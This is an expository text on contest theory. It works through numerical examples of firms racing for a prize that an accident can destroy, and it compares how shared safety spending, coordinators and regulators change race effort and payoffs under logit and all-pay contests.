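# Centrally coordinated safety spending in contests with shared prizes

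## Contests, shared risk and what a central coordinator decides

In economics, a contest is a game in which several players spend money or effort to improve their chances of winning a prize, and nobody gets that spending back. Economists have used contests to model lobbying, lawsuits, patent races, election campaigns and wars. In most of these models, the prize is secure and only the winner is uncertain. In some competitions, though, a disaster can destroy the prize for everybody.

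Suppose four firms are racing to bring a new technology to market. The first to finish gets a market worth $100 million, and the others get nothing. An accident at any one firm would turn the public against the technology and wipe out the market for all four, including the careful ones. Each firm decides how much to spend on speed and how much on preventing accidents. Left to themselves, the firms may each leave accident prevention to the others. One remedy is to let a central body set the safety budget for all of them, while each firm still chooses how much to spend on the race. That might well fix the neglect of safety, but it would also make the prize more valuable. The firms may then race harder and spend some or all of what they gain from safety on the race.

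### Race effort, safety spending and the effective prize

Race effort is spending that raises a contestant's own chance of winning, and contestants lose it whether they win or not. Contestant i spends x_i on race effort and s_i on safety, and the totals over all contestants are X and S. The survival probability p(S) is the chance that no disaster destroys the prize. Safety spending raises this probability, with diminishing returns. The effective prize is the prize V multiplied by p(S).

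If q_i is contestant i's chance of winning, its expected payoff is

q_i × p(S) × V − x_i − s_i.

A firm with a 25 percent chance of winning a prize of 100, which itself has an 80 percent chance of surviving, expects to receive 20. If the firm spends 10 on the race and 1 on safety, its expected profit is 9. The formula assumes risk-neutral contestants, who care only about the average outcome.

The standard definition of a contest allows for a prize of this kind. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, lets the value of the prize depend on what the contestants do. In the survey's main case, race effort adds to the prize, as when better entries make a competition more valuable. Here, safety spending raises the value of the prize instead, and it does not improve the spender's chance of winning.

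Writing survival as a function of the total S assumes that a unit of safety spending does the same good whichever firm makes it. That fits shared research into accident prevention better than it fits four separate plants, each with its own risk. Suppose each plant avoids an accident with probability π(s_i), independently of the others, so that the prize survives with probability π(s_1) × π(s_2) × π(s_3) × π(s_4). When all four firms spend the same amount, survival is π(S/4) to the fourth power, which again depends only on the total. Differentiating both versions at equal spending shows that an extra unit from one firm also has the same effect in each. The simplification is therefore fairly harmless while the firms behave alike, but it fails when one firm is careless, because in the second version the others cannot make up for a plant that is certain to have an accident.

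### Two rules for choosing a winner

A contest success function turns everyone's race effort into chances of winning. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya compare it to a production function, but one whose output is a probability and in which rivals' inputs count against one another.

In a logit contest, a contestant's chance of winning is its share of total effort, after a transformation that makes effort count for more or less:

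q_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r).

If nobody spends anything, each of the n contestants wins with probability 1/n. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced this form of contest in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which is spending aimed at capturing a privilege such as a monopoly licence. When r = 1, the contest works like a lottery in which each unit of effort buys one ticket.

The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness. Suppose three firms spend 10 each on the race and the fourth spends 20. With r = 0, effort is irrelevant and the fourth firm has a 25 percent chance of winning. Its chance rises to 40 percent with r = 1, 57 percent with r = 2 and 91 percent with r = 5. Jia and colleagues interpret a low exponent as a noisy contest, where luck often outweighs effort.

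Researchers use the term "logit" differently. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, uses it for all rules in which a contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total of some function of effort, including Tullock's formula. Corchón, and Jia and colleagues, use it only for the rule in which effort enters as an exponential and the chance of winning depends on the difference between efforts. Here, "logit contest" always means Tullock's formula, in which the chance of winning depends on the ratio of efforts, so it doesn't change if every firm doubles its effort. Yu's generalisation adds a headstart, a constant that gives a contestant some chance of winning even if it spends nothing. Four identical firms that start level do not need this term.

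Tullock's formula is used partly for convenience and partly because it can be derived from first principles, an argument Corchón credits to Stergios Skaperdas. The argument assumes some mild requirements, such as that more effort improves a contestant's chances and that chances don't depend on who the contestants are. It also assumes that the units used to measure effort make no difference, and that removing one contestant leaves the relative chances of the rest unchanged. Only Tullock's formula meets all these requirements. Corchón doubts the last one and gives a sports league as a counterexample. Team 1 always beats team 2, but team 3 sometimes beats team 1 and never beats team 2, so with all three in the league, teams 1 and 2 each win the title half the time. Without team 3, team 1 always wins. Technology races could work the same way if one entrant's approach threatens a particular rival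 more than the others.

In an all-pay contest, the highest effort wins for certain, ties are broken at random, and everyone bears the cost of their own effort. The rule comes from the literature on auctions. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, worked out the full set of equilibria, building on papers from the 1980s by Arye Hillman and co-authors. They list R&D races among its uses, alongside lobbying and job promotion. They also note that the all-pay contest is the limit of Tullock's formula as the exponent grows without bound. In the example above, the firm that spends 20 against three rivals at 10 would win every time, and so would a firm that spent 10.01.

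### Why a patent race can be a logit contest

A race to invent something can be modelled as a lottery rather than an all-pay contest, even though the first to finish takes everything, because finishing first is partly luck. Under fairly simple assumptions, each competitor's chance of winning takes exactly the logit form.

Let each firm commit its research budget x_i at the start. From then on, suppose, its chance of a breakthrough in any short interval is constant, at a rate h(x_i) that rises with the budget. Write H for the sum of all the firms' rates. The probability that nobody has succeeded by time t is e^(−Ht). Firm i wins at about time t if nobody has succeeded before and firm i succeeds just then, which has probability density h(x_i) × e^(−Ht). Adding this up over all possible times gives

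q_i = h(x_i) / H,

the firm's share of the total rate of discovery. If the rate is x_i^r, this is Tullock's formula. Baye and Hoppe proved a more general connection in 2003; as Giebe and Gürtler (2026), in *When is a contest "additive"?*, summarise it, certain rent-seeking contests, innovation tournaments and patent races are equivalent games.

The derivation assumes that the chance of success never changes, so what a firm has learned so far has no bearing on what it should do next. Doraszelski (2003) calls such races memoryless. A firm that has worked for five years is no closer to the finish than one that started this morning with the same budget. Because no firm can be ahead, the derivation can't account for firms that relax when they lead or give up when they trail.

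The derivation also assumes that a prize is worth the same whether it is won early or late. If firms discount the future at a rate ρ, the same sum gives h(x_i) / (ρ + H), and the contestants' shares add up to less than one. Jia and colleagues discuss a form with such a constant in the denominator, for contests that may end with no winner, and name Glenn Loury's 1979 model of patent races as its natural application. The plain logit contest therefore applies when delay matters little compared with losing.

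### Free-riding and rent dissipation

Safety spending is a public good among the contestants: all of them benefit from it, whoever pays. The usual condition for how much of a public good to buy follows in two lines, if race effort stays fixed for the moment. Let p′(S) be the increase in the survival probability from one more unit of safety spending. Since exactly one contestant will win the surviving prize, that unit is worth p′(S) × V to the group. It pays for itself as long as this exceeds its cost of 1, so the group as a whole should go on spending until

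p′(S) × V = 1.

A contestant deciding alone counts only its own part of the benefit, and stops when

q_i × p′(S) × V = 1.

The two conditions differ because of free-riding. Suppose one more unit of safety costs 1 and would raise the survival probability by two percentage points. With a prize of 100, that increase is worth 2 to the four firms together but only 0.5 to each. No firm will pay 1 to gain 0.5, although the group would gain twice the cost. With n equal contestants, each stops spending when another unit would still bring the group n times its cost, so free-riding gets worse as the number of contestants grows.

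In the first of these conditions, survival is valued at the full prize, but contestants spend part of the prize competing for it. A coordinator who looked only at these conditions would buy safety until the first one held, ignoring that spending. Rent dissipation is the share of the effective prize spent this way. If the effective prize is 80 and four firms each put 15 into the race, they spend 4 × 15 = 60 in total, and dissipation is 60/80, or 75 percent.

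Those figures match a standard result. In a logit contest with r = 1, where n identical contestants choose at the same time, total effort is (n − 1)/n of the prize, or three quarters with four contestants (Hinnosaar 2018, *Optimal sequential contests*). In the all-pay contest dissipation is complete, meaning that the contestants' total spending equals the value of the prize on average (Deng, Gafni and colleagues 2021, *From Monopoly to Competition*). Who gains from a safer prize therefore depends on the form of the contest.

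### Three kinds of coordination

Proposals to "coordinate on safety" can mean quite different things, depending on whose interests the central body serves and what it controls.

A members' coordinator sets safety spending, S, to maximise the contestants' joint payoff and leaves race effort, X, to them. An industry association that charges its members a levy and spends it on accident prevention would be an example. Because the chances of winning add up to one, the joint payoff is p(S) × V − X − S. The coordinator controls only S, though it may be able to foresee how X will change in response.

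Like the association, a public coordinator such as a safety regulator sets safety spending and leaves the race alone, but it also counts people outside the contest. Suppose a surviving technology brings outsiders benefits worth 100 and a disaster would do them harm worth 200. Including the 100 at stake for the contestants, survival then makes a difference of 400, so each percentage point of survival probability is worth 4 to the public coordinator, against 1 to the association. The public coordinator will therefore want more safety than the contestants would choose even if they could act as one. If the contestants have to pay for it, they may end up worse off than under their own association, even though the regulator has done its job.

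The third possibility is a planner who controls race effort as well. For the contestants as a group, race effort only shifts the chance of winning from one to another, so all of it is a loss. A planner acting for the four firms would have them spend nothing on the race, and each would still win one time in four. In most markets, such an arrangement would be a cartel. Corchón observes that a planner acting for society would stop many contests for monopoly rights but might subsidise contests in research and development, where the effort produces something useful.

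The planner is a helpful benchmark, but using it to argue for a safety body is misleading. Most of the gain under a planner may come from calling off the race, which a body that only sets safety spending cannot do.

### Two senses of a shared prize

The prize in the opening example is shared because its survival depends on every firm, even though one firm takes all of it. People also call a prize shared when the contestants divide it. Either meaning can apply without the other. For example, two firms could split a market that no accident threatens, or four firms could race for an undivided market that any of them could ruin.

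A prize can be divided in several ways. Corchón notes that q_i may stand for a contestant's share of the prize instead of the chance of winning it. The two are equivalent for risk-neutral contestants, because a quarter of 100 is worth as much to them as a one-in-four chance of 100, and effort raises either in the same way. Baranski and Goel (2025), in *The effect of competition in contests*, study a fixed budget that a designer splits into prizes by rank. The splits range from giving everything to the top contestant to giving equal amounts to all but the last. With four contestants and a budget of 100, equal prizes for all but the last would be 33.3 each for the top three and nothing for the fourth.

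A simpler scheme divides a fraction a of the prize equally among all contestants and gives the rest to the winner. With a = 0.4 and a prize of 100, each of the four firms receives 10 and the winner receives a further 60. Unlike in a winner-takes-all contest, the losers then have something to lose in a disaster.

### The baseline example

The static models, in which each contestant makes its choices once, can all use the same numbers. There are four contestants (n = 4) and the prize is worth 100 (V = 100). The survival probability is

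p(S) = S / (1 + S).

A unit of safety spending and a unit of race effort each cost one unit of money. Contestants pay for the two separately, so a firm can buy more of both, and spending on safety does not slow it down.

| Total safety spending S | Survival probability p(S) | Effective prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 4 | 80% | 80 |
| 9 | 90% | 90 |
| 19 | 95% | 95 |

Returns to safety spending diminish quickly. The first unit adds 50 to the effective prize, but raising S from 9 to 19 adds only 5.

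The first row implies that disaster is certain if nobody spends anything on safety. Few real technologies are that dangerous, and the example sets p(0) = 0 only to keep the arithmetic simple. A more realistic version would make the probability that the prize survives p₀ + (1 − p₀) × S/(1 + S), where p₀ is the probability without any safety spending. If p₀ is 60 percent, each unit of safety spending raises the survival probability by only 40 percent as much as in the table, so every contestant and coordinator has less reason to buy it. The amounts in the example show how the incentives work and are not estimates for any industry.

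## Logit contests: safety set before the race and during it

How much safety the contestants want to buy depends on how much of the effective prize, W = p(S) × V, they keep after paying for the race.

### Racing for a prize of known size

Contestant i chooses its race effort x_i to maximise q_i × W − x_i. In a logit contest with decisiveness r, one more unit of effort raises its chance of winning by r × q_i × (1 − q_i) / x_i. The contestant adds effort until this increase, multiplied by the prize, equals the unit's cost of 1. If n identical contestants all spend the same amount x, each wins with probability 1/n, and the condition becomes

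r × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n) × W / x = 1.

Solving for x gives r(n − 1)W/n² for each contestant, so total effort is

X = r(n − 1)W/n.

Each contestant expects to receive W/n and pays x, which leaves it with

W × (n − r(n − 1))/n².

Corchón gives the same formulas for exponents up to 1 and proves that the equilibrium is unique in that range.

The formulas also hold for somewhat more decisive contests. A contestant can always spend nothing and receive nothing, so the equilibrium holds only if its payoff is not negative, which requires r ≤ n/(n − 1), or 4/3 with four firms. The more general model in *Rent-Seeking Contest When the Prize Increases with Aggregate Efforts* (Chung, 1996) gives the same upper bound on r when the prize does not respond to effort. At that limit, total spending in the race equals the whole effective prize, as it does in an all-pay contest.

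Total effort is a constant share of W, so a prize that is a third larger attracts a third more effort. This proportionality depends on payoffs being linear in money. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2018) show in *Rent-seeking incentives in share contests* that a larger prize can reduce effort when contestants divide it and care much less about each further unit they receive. Their example is lobby groups that fight harder over public funds when budgets shrink. Firms that maximise expected profit are closer to the linear case.

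### Safety set before the race

Suppose the four firms choose their safety budgets first, everyone sees the total, and then the race begins. Each firm can work out how the race will go. If it spends s_i on safety, it expects a final payoff of

p(S) × V × (n − r(n − 1))/n² − s_i,

and it stops spending when

p′(S) × V × (n − r(n − 1))/n² = 1.

In the baseline example with r = 1, the fraction is 1/16. One more unit of safety adds 100/(1 + S)² to the effective prize, so the firms stop when 100/(1 + S)² = 16, which gives S = 1.5. Any split of the 1.5 among the firms is an equilibrium, because a firm's incentive to add another unit depends only on the total. If the firms split it equally, each expects 15 from the prize, spends 11.25 on the race and 0.375 on safety, and keeps 3.375.

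A members' coordinator counts the benefit to all four firms, so it raises total safety spending S until n times the benefit to one firm equals 1. Here that means 100/(1 + S)² = 4, or S = 4. The survival probability rises from 60 to 80 percent, which raises the effective prize from 60 to 80 and total race effort from 45 to 60. Each firm keeps 4 after paying an equal levy of 1 for safety.

The coordinator has ended free-riding, but each firm is only slightly better off. Of the 20 added to the effective prize, firms spend 15 on the race and 2.5 on extra safety. The remaining 2.5 is a gain of 0.625 per firm.

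The race becomes more intense because winning is worth more. When the effective prize rises from 60 to 80, the value of an extra percentage point on a firm's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so each firm puts in more effort. Free-riding had limited this effort by keeping the prize small.

Each firm's share of the benefit is only 1/16, although its chance of winning is 1/4, because its rivals compete harder for a larger prize. If the effective prize grows by 1 and nobody changes their effort, the firm gains 1/4. But the other three firms add 9/16 of a unit of effort between them, which lowers the firm's chance of winning and reduces its expected payoff by 3/16. That leaves a gain of 1/4 − 3/16 = 1/16. The firm also raises its own effort, but this doesn't change the result, because it had already chosen its effort so that a small change would not affect its payoff.

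With r = 1, a firm's share of the benefit is 1/n², which shrinks quickly as the number of firms grows. With ten firms instead of four, the first unit of safety would add at most 100 to the effective prize, and each firm would keep one hundredth of that, so no firm would spend anything on safety. A coordinator for the ten firms would still buy about 2.2 units and raise the survival probability to 68 percent.

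A safer prize can also attract new competitors. In Corchón's model of entry, firms keep joining a contest until they would do equally well elsewhere. Suppose a fifth firm can earn 3 in another business. With r = 1, each of five firms would keep W/25 from the race before safety costs. The fifth firm stays out when W = 60, because it would keep only 2.4, but enters when W = 80, because it would keep 3.2 if it does not have to share the safety costs. The original four then also keep 3.2 each before paying for safety, less than the 3.75 they each kept when the prize was riskier, at W = 60. An association that pays for safety may therefore need a way to charge new entrants.

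A planner who could also stop the race would do far better for the firms. The planner would buy safety until 100/(1 + S)² = 1, which gives S = 9 and an effective prize of 90. With no race effort, each firm would keep (90 − 9)/4 = 20.25. Coordinating safety alone achieves about 4 percent of the gain from 3.375 to 20.25.

Economists have studied the same problem in cartels. Steen and Sørgard (2010), in *Semicollusion*, survey industries where firms collude on one choice and compete on others, for example by fixing prices while competing on advertising. Fershtman and Gandal (1994), in *Disadvantageous Semicollusion*, argue that economists must consider how such collusion affects other forms of competition, such as investment in capacity or research, before judging it. Under the members' coordinator, firms collude on safety and compete on effort. When the coordinator sets safety first, it can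 allow for the extra competition, so the members as a group are never worse off than if the same number of firms chose safety separately.

### Safety and effort chosen at the same time

The outcome changes if the firms choose safety and race effort at the same time, because no firm can then respond to another's safety budget. The same analysis applies if firms choose safety earlier but keep it secret, since rivals still can't see the spending before they commit their own effort.

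A firm deciding alone now takes its rivals' effort as given, so the free-riding condition for fixed race effort applies, and the firm stops adding safety spending when p′(S) × V/n = 1. In the baseline example this gives 100/(1 + S)² = 4, so S = 4. The survival probability is 80 percent, total effort is 60, and each firm keeps 4. Without coordination, the firms reach the same result that the members' coordinator achieved by setting safety before the race.

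A safer prize is worth racing harder for, and a better chance of winning makes safety more valuable, so a firm might gain by changing its safety and effort together even if it can't gain by changing either alone. With four firms, the equilibrium holds because no combination of safety and effort earns a firm more than its equilibrium payoff of 4. With ten firms and otherwise the same numbers, it doesn't hold, because a firm would gain slightly by spending nothing on safety and racing a little less.

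If a members' coordinator chooses safety at the same time as the four firms choose effort, it also takes race effort as given and so follows the group's condition for fixed effort, p′(S) × V = 1. That gives S = 9 and an effective prize of 90. The firms expect this and together spend 67.5 on the race. Each receives 22.5 on average, spends 16.875 on the race and 2.25 on safety, and keeps 3.375. Coordination raises the survival probability from 80 to 90 percent but reduces every firm's payoff.

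| Arrangement (r = 1) | Safety spending S | Survival | Total race effort | Net payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first, separate firms | 1.5 | 60% | 45 | 3.375 |
| Safety first, members' coordinator | 4 | 80% | 60 | 4 |
| Same time, separate firms | 4 | 80% | 60 | 4 |
| Same time, members' coordinator | 9 | 90% | 67.5 | 3.375 |
| Planner who also stops the race | 9 | 90% | 0 | 20.25 |

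The payoff of 3.375 appears twice only because of the example's survival function. If p(S) were 1 − e^(−S), separate firms that set safety first would keep 4.79 each, and firms with a same-time coordinator would keep 5.04. The highest payoff possible without stopping the race would be 5.20, and separate firms would again reach it by choosing safety and effort together. The same-time coordinator would still lower payoffs, but by much less, because extra safety is cheaper under this function.

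### Why commitment matters

The same-time coordinator makes its members worse off even though it wants to help them and understands the race. Suppose it announces that it will spend only 4 on safety. If the firms believe it, they put 60 into the race. Another unit of safety then costs 1 and adds 100/25 = 4 to the effective prize. Since race effort is now fixed, the coordinator serves its members best by breaking its promise and spending 9, which would leave each firm with 5.25. But the firms can foresee this, so they race for a prize of 90 from the start and each ends up with 3.375.

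Acting later doesn't help the coordinator, whose best choice is still 9 however much the firms have already spent on the race. The firms know the coordinator will step in, and they set their race budgets accordingly.

To do better, the coordinator has to commit before the race. It could collect a fixed levy, publish the budget and give up the power to raise more. Such a rule helps the members by capping safety spending.

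People outside the contest, unlike the firms, would want a coordinator that can't commit. Suppose, as before, that survival brings outsiders a benefit of 100 and saves them from a harm of 200. Raising the survival probability from 80 to 90 percent is then worth 30 to them and costs the four firms 2.5 in total.

A public coordinator that sets safety before the race would buy still more of it. Each unit of survival probability is worth 300 to outsiders and 25 to the contestants after their spending on the race, so the coordinator buys safety until 325/(1 + S)² = 1. This comes to about 17 units and raises survival to 94 percent. If the firms split the cost, each keeps about 1.65, roughly half of what it keeps without coordination.

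Commitment has the reverse effect when firms act separately. They spend 1.5 in total on safety when their safety budgets are visible before the race, but 4 when the budgets are hidden, which also leaves them better off. Rivals who see a firm's safety budget learn that the prize is worth more, so they race harder. Requiring firms to publish their safety budgets before the race would therefore reduce safety in this model, unless a coordinator also set the amount. The model leaves out the usual reasons for disclosure, such as letting outsiders check that a firm has done the work.

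Hinnosaar finds another way that public commitment can reduce spending on a common good. In the model, each player divides a fixed budget between private consumption and a public good that makes everyone's consumption more valuable. If players move in turn and see earlier choices, early players consume more and leave the contributions to later ones. Total contributions are largest when choices are hidden. The early players hold back so that others will contribute, whereas firms that set safety before a race also hold back because safety provokes their rivals.

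Committing to race effort is different. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, start from Avinash Dixit's result that when two evenly matched players compete for a fixed prize, neither gains from committing to slightly more or less effort than it would choose in a simultaneous contest. Klunover and Morgan (2019), in *A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort*, describe the property behind this result, which is that a player's best effort is highest when its rival exerts the same effort. Near that peak, a small change by one player hardly changes the other's effort. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi then let effort damage the prize, as fighting damages disputed land. Even identical players now generally have a reason to commit, because each player's effort also changes the value of the prize the other is competing for.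 Safety spending also changes that value, but raises it.

### When coordination helps and when it hurts

At r = 1, separate firms choosing safety and effort together happen to buy exactly the amount of safety that is best for them as a group. This does not depend on the survival function. If the race will follow the usual formulas, the contestants' joint payoff is

p(S) × V × (n − r(n − 1))/n − S,

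and it is highest when

p′(S) × V × (n − r(n − 1))/n = 1.

Separate firms choosing at the same time stop adding to safety spending when p′(S) × V/n = 1. The two conditions are identical when n − r(n − 1) = 1, which means r = 1. Each firm ignores both the benefit of safety to its rivals and the extra racing that a safer prize causes. These are mistakes from the group's point of view, but they cancel when r = 1.

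If r is below 1, luck matters more and the race uses up less of the prize. Free-riding is then the bigger problem, so separate firms buy too little safety. If r is above 1, the race uses up so much of the prize that separate firms buy too much. A same-time coordinator buys more than separate firms in every case, because it corrects the free-riding but still ignores the extra racing, so it makes the firms worse off whenever r is 1 or more. Below 1, it may help or hurt, depending on how far it overshoots.

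With the baseline numbers, separate firms spend 4 on safety and a coordinator that sets safety during the race spends 9, whatever the value of r. Only the best amount of safety spending and the payoffs depend on r.

| Decisiveness r | Best S for the contestants jointly | Payoff each, separate firms (S = 4) | Payoff each, same-time coordinator (S = 9) | Payoff each at the best S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
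| 0.5 | 6.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| 2/3 | 6.1 | 9 | 9 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |

The break-even point is r = 2/3. In a noisier race, the firms gain from coordinating even if the coordinator can't commit before the race. At r = 1.2, the same coordinator reduces their profits to zero. A coordinator that can commit chooses the best S in each row, so its members don't face this danger.

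This result makes it hard to recommend a safety body based only on the shape of the safety problem, because the case for one also depends on how much luck affects the race and whether the body can commit in advance. With r = 0, nobody races and coordination just eliminates free-riding, which is the situation people usually have in mind when they call safety a public good.

### Published models in which spending changes the prize

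Economists have long studied contests in which the players' spending changes the prize, but usually the same spending also helps a player win. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi distinguish models in which players choose the size of the prize directly from models in which it changes as a side effect of their competitive effort. Safety spending is a direct choice of this kind. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi's examples include a model by Kai Konrad in which an incumbent first invests in a project and then spends effort defending the returns against a challenger. Safety set before a race follows the same sequence, except that all the contestants can invest.

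Chung's model belongs to the other group. The prize rises with the contestants' total effort, as when research by every firm in a patent race makes the eventual monopoly more profitable. Each unit of effort benefits the other contestants by enlarging the prize and harms them by reducing their chances of winning it, so it isn't obvious in advance whether the contestants will spend too much or too little.

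Chung proves that contestants always spend too much when r = 1. At the total that is best for the group, a small increase in one contestant's effort does not change the group's net surplus, because the extra prize just covers the extra cost. But it increases that contestant's chance of getting the surplus, so every contestant wants to spend more. In one of Chung's examples, the prize is twice the square root of total effort. The best total is 1, but two contestants together spend 2.25 and lose a quarter of the surplus they could have had.

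If the contest is noisy enough, the result reverses. Chung finds that contestants spend too much when r is above a threshold and too little when r is below it. The threshold is the best total effort divided by the prize it produces, or 1/2 in the square-root example.

These results can't be applied directly to safety. Chung's contestants overspend on improving the prize because the same spending helps them win it, and safety spending gives a firm no such advantage. In the baseline example, separate firms overspend on the race and underspend on safety compared with a planner who could stop the race. That planner would buy 9 units of safety, while separate firms never buy more than 4. At r = 1.2, the firms' safety spending counts as "too much" only because the race will waste most of the extra prize.

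Spending can also reduce the prize. *Rent shrinking* compares a standard contest with one where this happens, and finds that firms spend less in the shrinking contest. If racing made an accident more likely, each firm would similarly have some reason to race less, to protect the prize. The baseline example leaves out this effect.

Free-riding may be weaker than the formulas imply if wealth affects what contestants want. Riaz, Shogren and Johnson (1992), in *Contests with Endogenously Valued Prizes*, study groups that lobby for public goods, with explicit assumptions about their members' tastes. As a group grows, income effects limit free-riding, and its total lobbying spending rises. The firms in the baseline example value every unit of profit equally, so income effects do not limit their free-riding.

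The logit form matters too. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, Sorokin and Matros (2026) point out that under Tullock's formula, extra effort by the player who is ahead always makes the other player's next unit of effort less effective, an effect they call suppression. In a research race, suppression might describe strong patents, which help a leading firm shut others out. Where knowledge leaks easily, the leader's research may instead help the firm behind, an effect they call empowerment. They propose a two-player rule that allows both effects and argue that several familiar results in contest theory depend on suppression.

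Their rule also shows how much the effect of a safer prize depends on the form of the contest. In its simplest version, with neither suppression nor empowerment, the first player's chance of winning is ½ + (x − y)(c − b(x + y)), where x and y are the two players' efforts and b and c are positive constants. For a prize W, each player's best effort is (c − 1/W)/(2b). Effort rises with the prize towards a ceiling of c/(2b), so once the prize is large, each player keeps nearly half of any further increase. A coordinator would therefore have less to fear from racing in this contest than in a logit contest, where effort uses up the same share of every increase.

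### Unequal contestants

When contestants differ, they benefit unequally from a safer prize, and the strongest benefits most. Suppose r = 1 and a unit of race effort costs contestant i an amount c_i. Corchón shows that if m contestants are active, each of them wins with probability

q_i = 1 − (m − 1) × c_i / (c_1 + … + c_m).

The size of the prize doesn't appear in this formula, so safety doesn't change anyone's chance of winning. The condition for the best effort implies that contestant i's race costs are q_i × (1 − q_i) × W. This leaves it with q_i² × W, so its gain from survival rises with the square of its chance of winning.

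Klunover and Morgan give a small example in which the players differ in how much they value the prize, not in their costs. The first values it at 1 and the second at 2. They spend 2/9 and 4/9 on effort, so the second player wins two times out of three. Net of effort, their expected payoffs are 1/9 and 8/9. The second player therefore gains eight times as much from the contest, and would also gain eight times as much from a given increase in survival.

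Suppose one of the four baseline firms pays 0.75 for a unit of race effort and the others pay 1. That firm, the leader, then wins 40 percent of the time, and each of the others wins 20 percent. Suppose also that the firms set safety spending before the race and each decides alone. The leader keeps 16 percent of any increase in the effective prize, so it wants total safety spending of 3. Each of the others keeps 4 percent and wants a total of only 1. The leader therefore pays for all the safety. Survival is 75 percent, compared with 60 percent when the firms were equal.

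Inequality has reduced free-riding overall, but it complicates any agreement. A members' coordinator would buy about 4.3 units of safety and raise survival to 81 percent. With an equal levy, the leader's payoff would rise from 9 to 11.9, while each of the others' would fall from 3 to 2.2. Charging firms in proportion to what they gain from survival would still leave each weaker firm with only about 2.6, less than the 3 it had when it got its safety for free. The leader would have to pay more than 80 percent of the bill to leave the others no worse off than before, and it would still gain.

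The cancellation at r = 1 also disappears when firms choose safety and effort at the same time. Firms acting separately buy the 5.3 units of safety the leader wants, but 4.3 would be best for the four together. In general, the leader counts a share of the benefit equal to its chance of winning, q_i, while the group keeps only the sum of the squared chances, which is smaller unless all active contestants are equal. A coordinator that sets safety while firms choose effort still buys 9 units, so it moves the firms further from their joint optimum.

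A large enough disadvantage drives a firm out of the race. Under Corchón's conditions, if three firms pay 1 for a unit of effort, a fourth stops competing once its cost per unit reaches 1.5. It then has no stake in the prize and no reason to contribute to safety.

*Asymmetric endogenous prize contests*, by Damianov, Sanders and Yildizparlak, studies two players who face the same rising costs, but one of whom starts ahead. The prize depends on their total performance. The underdog makes at least as much effort as the favourite but wins no more often. As in Chung's model, both spend more than is best for them as a pair, and the underdog overspends by more. If the favourite's advantage is lower costs instead of a head start, the favourite makes more effort.

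With a head start, a safer prize can also change the players' chances of winning. The head start is fixed, while effort grows with the prize. If the cost of effort is quadratic, the gap between the two players' performances stays bounded as the prize grows, so their chances of winning move towards one half. The favourite might then oppose some safety spending that would raise the two players' combined payoff, because the safer prize would improve its rival's chance of winning.

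*Existence and Uniqueness of Pure Nash Equilibrium in Asymmetric Contests* (Hirai, 2012) proves that, under standard assumptions, contests with unequal players have a single equilibrium when the prize rises with total effort. Damianov and colleagues prove the same for their two-player contest. Neither proof covers contestants who choose safety separately from effort. Even the baseline example, with four identical firms, has many equilibria, which all have the same total safety spending but differ in which firms pay for it.

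## All-pay contests: why contestants may gain nothing from a safer prize

In a logit contest with r = 1, four equal firms together keep a quarter of the effective prize, so each has some reason to care whether the prize survives. In an all-pay contest, where the highest effort always wins, equal firms keep nothing on average, no matter how safe the prize is.

### Why equal contestants spend the whole prize

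Suppose the effective prize is 80 and each of four firms plans to spend 20. They would tie, and each would break even on average. But a firm that spent 20.01 would win for certain and make a profit of almost 60, so its rivals would want to spend even more. Spending could rise this way until one firm spent 80, the full value of the prize. The other three would then be sure to lose and would do better to spend nothing, but if they did, the leader could win with almost nothing. Whatever fixed amounts the firms plan to spend, at least one has a reason to change. As Baye and colleagues note, the only equilibria are ones in which firms randomise. Firms don't have to choose their budgets by chance for this to apply, as long as rivals can't predict them.

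A firm will randomise only among efforts that it expects to pay equally well. Let F(x) be the probability that a given rival spends less than x, and write W for the effective prize. Against three rivals, a firm that spends x wins with probability F(x)³ and expects F(x)³ × W − x. If all four firms use the same strategy, an effort close to zero almost always loses and costs almost nothing, so its expected payoff is zero. Every other effort the firm uses must then also have an expected payoff of zero:

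F(x)³ × W − x = 0, so F(x) = (x/W)^(1/3) for efforts between 0 and W.

The average effort under this distribution is W/4, so the four firms together spend W on average. With W = 80, each firm spends less than 10 half the time and more than 40 about one time in five. Total spending in a single race can be well above or below 80.

Baye and colleagues show that with three or more equal contestants, there are also equilibria in which two always race while the others stay out or join only some of the time. In every equilibrium, though, each contestant has an expected payoff of zero and total effort averages W.

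### Setting safety before the race

Suppose the firms set their safety budgets first, everyone sees the total, and then they race. Each firm expects zero from the race whatever the effective prize, so a firm that spends s_i on safety expects −s_i overall, and no firm spends anything on safety.

A members' coordinator would make the same choice. On average, the firms' total effort equals the whole effective prize, so their joint payoff is −S, which is highest when S is zero. Coordination solves the free-riding problem, but the firms still gain nothing from safety.

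In the baseline example, the prize then never survives, so nobody races for it. If the prize had a 60 percent chance of surviving without safety spending, the firms would spend 60 on the race and still not pay to make the prize safer.

Suppose a public mandate requires total safety spending of 4. The chance of survival rises from 0 to 80 percent, and total effort rises from 0 to 80. Each firm's expected payoff falls to −1 if the firms share the cost and stays at zero if taxpayers pay.

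People outside the contest may still want the mandate. If survival makes a difference of 300 to them, as in the earlier example, an 80 percent chance of it is worth 240. A public coordinator would add safety until 300/(1 + S)² = 1, or about 16.3 units, which is close to the 17 it would buy in the logit contest. In the logit contest, the firms would still make a small profit after paying for this safety. In the all-pay contest, each would lose about 4.1, so the industry would resist paying more strongly.

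Firms that expect to lose money may also leave. If those that stay must share the cost of the 4 units, two firms would lose 2 each, while a single remaining firm would have no rivals and would keep 80 − 4 = 76. A mandate could therefore drive out competitors until only one firm remains.

The mandate raises survival to 80 percent in this example because racing does not cause accidents. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), where AI labs' speed adds to the danger, labs offset part of an imposed increase in safety by racing faster.

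### A loss that every contestant shares

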